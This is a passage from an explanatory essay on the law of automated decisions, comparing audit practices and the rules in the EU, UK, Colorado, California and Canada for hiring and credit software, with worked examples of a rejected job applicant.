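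Critics worry that weak audits make bad systems look safe, which some call *audit washing*. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that used only test data and showed every result in green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" although the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A manager who sees such a result may stop looking for problems. Australian ministers similarly used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend Robodebt as lawful.

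A weak audit can still give outsiders something to examine. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the missing data only because the law required employers to publish how many applicants they had left out. This is a good reason to publish audits in detail, but not to let anyone summarise them as a pass. An auditor could instead report, for example, that the impact ratio for women was 0.9, that the sex of 100 applicants was unknown, and that nobody had tested whether the scores predict good work.

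## What does the law require?

An auditor who finds a fault can usually only recommend a correction, so the law determines what happens next. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish audits but not to act on them. The broader rules below cover more kinds of decision, and most give the people affected some rights. These rules differ most in how much human involvement is needed before a decision no longer counts as automated.

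| | Which decisions count | What must happen beforehand | What the person learns | Who reviews | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: GDPR** | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A permitted ground and a data protection assessment | That software decides, how, and the likely consequences | A person, on request afterwards | Data protection authorities and courts |
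| **EU: AI Act** (these duties from December 2027) | Decisions that high-risk systems make or assist | Testing by the developer, trained overseers at the deployer | That the system is in use and, on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | The overseers, during use | National market surveillance authorities |
| **UK** | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A data protection assessment | Information about the decision | A person, on request afterwards | The ICO and courts |
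| **Colorado** (from January 2027) | Decisions that software materially influences | Notice to the person, documentation from the developer | The software's role and, on request, its name, version and data sources | A trained person, on request afterwards | The attorney general |
| **California** (from January 2027) | Significant decisions without human involvement, at larger businesses | Detailed notice and a risk assessment | On request, how the software used their data | A person who can overturn the decision, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
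| **Canada** | Decisions that federal departments automate or support with software | A published impact assessment and tests for bias | Notice and an explanation | A person makes the final decision if the impact is high | The Treasury Board |

### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's examples include online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have someone at the organisation intervene.

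An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely signs it. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic.

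The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the article covers some credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not made the lending decision.

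In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

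This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The suggestion about different data is the weak point, because a bank can truthfully tell a borrower how much lower her debt would have had to be for a different decision and leave out the effect of her postcode.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for employers and lenders to justify automation, but the proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

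The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and several other uses as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. Software for some minor tasks is exempt unless it profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants does.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people that it makes or assists decisions about them. Neither article requires deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

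Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness, and life and health insurers. A council that automated its rent grants would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision.

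These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027. It is in a different chapter from the other three articles, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which the postponement also covers.

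### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones allow most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still need explicit consent or a specific legal justification.

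Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When assessing this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling the person. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to define meaningful involvement more precisely in regulations.

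These safeguards depend on the organisation recognising that its decision is automated. The ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment found that many employers did not recognise this. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for a person to review her case.

### Colorado

Colorado's first law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. It was the broadest such law that any US state had enacted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. It never took effect. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor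 signed it on 14 May.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the 2024 act's duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with its compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The 2024 act would also have made deployers state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new act requires only a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, so a rejected applicant could learn that a score counted against her without learning why it was low.

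Developers still have to tell deployers what the software is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it should not be used. Both developers and deployers have to keep records, including version numbers where relevant, for at least three years. People can correct wrong facts and ask for "meaningful human review", which in Colorado means a check made after the decision, or what earlier sections call an appeal. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not "default to the system output". But deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

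The act covers any output that is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the result. On 19 November the attorney general adopted rules that presume a software-generated score, rank or recommendation about someone materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the rules at length.

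In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list. Relevant evidence includes whether the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so.

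Decisions that went against the software also count as evidence. They are one reasonable sign of independence, but an employer could produce them by overruling the software at random. The presumption determines only whether the act applies, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

An employer has to tell applicants about the software before using it and describe the software's role within 30 days of a rejection. An employer that skips these steps because it plans to rebut the presumption will have broken the law if its evidence proves too weak.

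The deadlines are also long for someone who needs a job. Under the rules, an employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027 and sends the disclosure on 3 February, the last day allowed. If she asks for a review that day, the employer can take until 20 March, and may well have filled the job by then.

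The act also exempts hospitals in Colorado and health insurers from most of its duties, except when they hire and manage staff. Most of these duties would therefore not apply to an insurer's decision to stop paying for a patient's nursing care.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must first give a deployer or developer 60 days to correct any violation he thinks can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

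Colorado's attorney general cannot currently enforce the state's 2024 AI act. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act would force developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department then intervened, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

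The parties agreed to pause the case while lawmakers reconsidered the act, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado made the pause binding in its *Minute Order* (2026). The order prohibits the attorney general from investigating or penalising any violation of the act or its replacement that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. A violation in January 2027 may therefore never lead to a penalty, even if Colorado wins.

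xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to request the injunction. If the period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final, so the deadline could be later. xAI may also need new arguments, because the replacement act no longer contains the duty to prevent discrimination that it objected to most.

### California and Canada

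California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 people or households. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's, which apply to organisations of any size. California's rules cover only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

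A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Many commenters feared that the draft rules would cover common software such as spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final test excludes tools that only assist, if the person really does the analysis.

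Businesses that meet this definition must do more than Colorado requires. Before collecting the data, they must explain what information affects the output, how they will use the output and what happens to people who opt out. They must let people opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. According to Mondaq's *California's ADMT Regulations*, businesses must offer at least two ways to opt out. People can also ask how the software processed their data and whether a person was involved.

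Under an exception for hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules separately require a risk assessment, but businesses that were already using such software before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only federal departments. Before using a system, a department must answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must also check that the data are relevant and accurate, test for bias, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The government oversees its own compliance through the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that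 issued the directive.

### One rejection under each law

Suppose software gives a job applicant a match score of 34 out of 100. The recruiter glances at the score and rejects her.

In the EU, this is very probably a solely automated decision, since the recruiter only clicked. The employer therefore needs one of the GDPR's three grounds. Consent is a weak ground because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. The employer could argue that it had too many applications for people to read, but it would have to show that automation was necessary and not just cheaper.

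The SCHUFA ruling might also make the software company responsible for the score. But that case involved an independent credit agency, while many hiring tools process data on the employer's behalf, so the employer remains responsible.

UK law would also treat the rejection as automated, but the employer would not need a special ground unless it used sensitive data. The employer would have to tell the applicant about the decision and let her contest it. Colorado's act would also apply, and the employer would have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

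California's rules would apply if the business is large enough. The applicant would be entitled to a notice and, on request, an account of how the software used her data. She might have no right to an appeal if the employer can show that the software works. Canada's directive would not help her, because it does not cover private employers.

Suppose instead that the recruiter sees the same score but spends ten minutes on her application, notices that she lacks a licence the job requires, and could have put her through to an interview. The decision would fall outside Article 22, the UK's new articles and California's rules. Colorado's law would still presume that the score influenced the decision, although the employer could probably prove otherwise if the recruiter made notes. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act would apply to the software in both cases.

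Most real decisions fall between the two. A recruiter might see the 34, skim the CV for half a minute and find nothing to change her mind. She has read more than the score and has the authority to disagree with it, so an employer in London or Los Angeles could argue that she was meaningfully involved. But in experiments, people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Colorado's presumption deals with this better, because the employer has to show that the recruiter reached her own view.

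### Preventing harm or disclosing it

Colorado replaced its 2024 act, moving from duties to prevent harm towards duties to tell people about decisions and reconsider them. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports a wider shift in state laws from bias audits to transparency, and mentions a similar bill in Connecticut.

There is a reasonable case for this. A duty to prevent discrimination requires someone to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and measures of fairness conflict. An impact assessment can also become paperwork that nobody uses. Disclosure and reconsideration deal with an individual, who may have facts that no assessment would have revealed. They also leave existing protections in place. Colorado's act states that using software is no defence against a discrimination claim. It divides fault between developers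 and deployers according to how much each contributed, and voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

Businesses object to the new duties too. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's, and asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools are exempt if a person "retains full decision authority". Different thresholds do make compliance harder for companies that operate in both states. But employers could qualify for the proposed exemption by giving recruiters authority that they may never use.

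The complaint about timing is stronger. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Failing that, the Chamber wanted a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but he had not defined the phrase and the offer would not bind him later. The Chamber also pointed out that nobody had estimated what compliance would cost.

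Employers had only 43 days between the adoption of the rules and 1 January, very little time to train reviewers. But they had known the main duties since May, and the court order gives them more time in practice. Some companies should also be familiar with the response deadlines. Lenders told the attorney general in AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that the draft's response times matched those in California's privacy law.

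The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment filed by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student. Thornhill argued that people cannot use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Thornhill therefore asked for reasons specific to each decision and a record of what the reviewer considered.

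This objection describes the main weakness of Colorado's approach. From a list of data categories, the applicant would learn that the software used her employment history, but not that it counted a career break against her. Even with a better explanation, she would have to request a review, and the record of US health insurance suggests that most people do not. A duty to test the software for discrimination would protect people who never complain, unlike a right to reconsideration.

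### Which laws require a sound decision?

An employer can clearly explain a decision that the evidence does not support and offer a prompt appeal. None of these regimes requires every automated decision to be sound, but some come closer than others.

The AI Act goes furthest for private organisations. Developers of high-risk systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and use relevant, sufficiently representative data. Article 10 also requires them to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For example, a developer that sold a forecast of how long people stay in a job as a measure of diligence would have to write down that assumption, and a regulator could then question it. However, these duties apply to the system as a whole, so a system that met them could still produce an unsound decision about one person.

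The GDPR and its UK version require organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. In the SCHUFA case, the court also referred to the GDPR's introductory text, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. This text gives people contesting a score a basis for questioning the method behind it. Canada's directive requires departments to check their data and test their systems, and Canadian courts can overturn federal decisions that are unreasonable.

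California's hiring exception is unusual because it gives employers a practical reason to validate their software. To avoid offering opt-outs and appeals, an employer needs evidence that the tool works for the job in question. An employer that offers an appeal instead has no such incentive under this part of the rules.

Colorado's act is mostly about disclosure and reconsideration. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but the right to correction expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. A good reviewer might see that the score meant nothing, but the act does not require the employer to have any evidence for it.

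Suppose a tool ranked job applicants by the length of their covering letters. Employers in Colorado could use it if they told applicants about it, described its role in each rejection and offered a review. Discrimination law would usually require an employer to show that the length of a letter was relevant to the job if the tool excluded many more people from one ethnic group than from others, but not if it excluded good applicants from every group equally.
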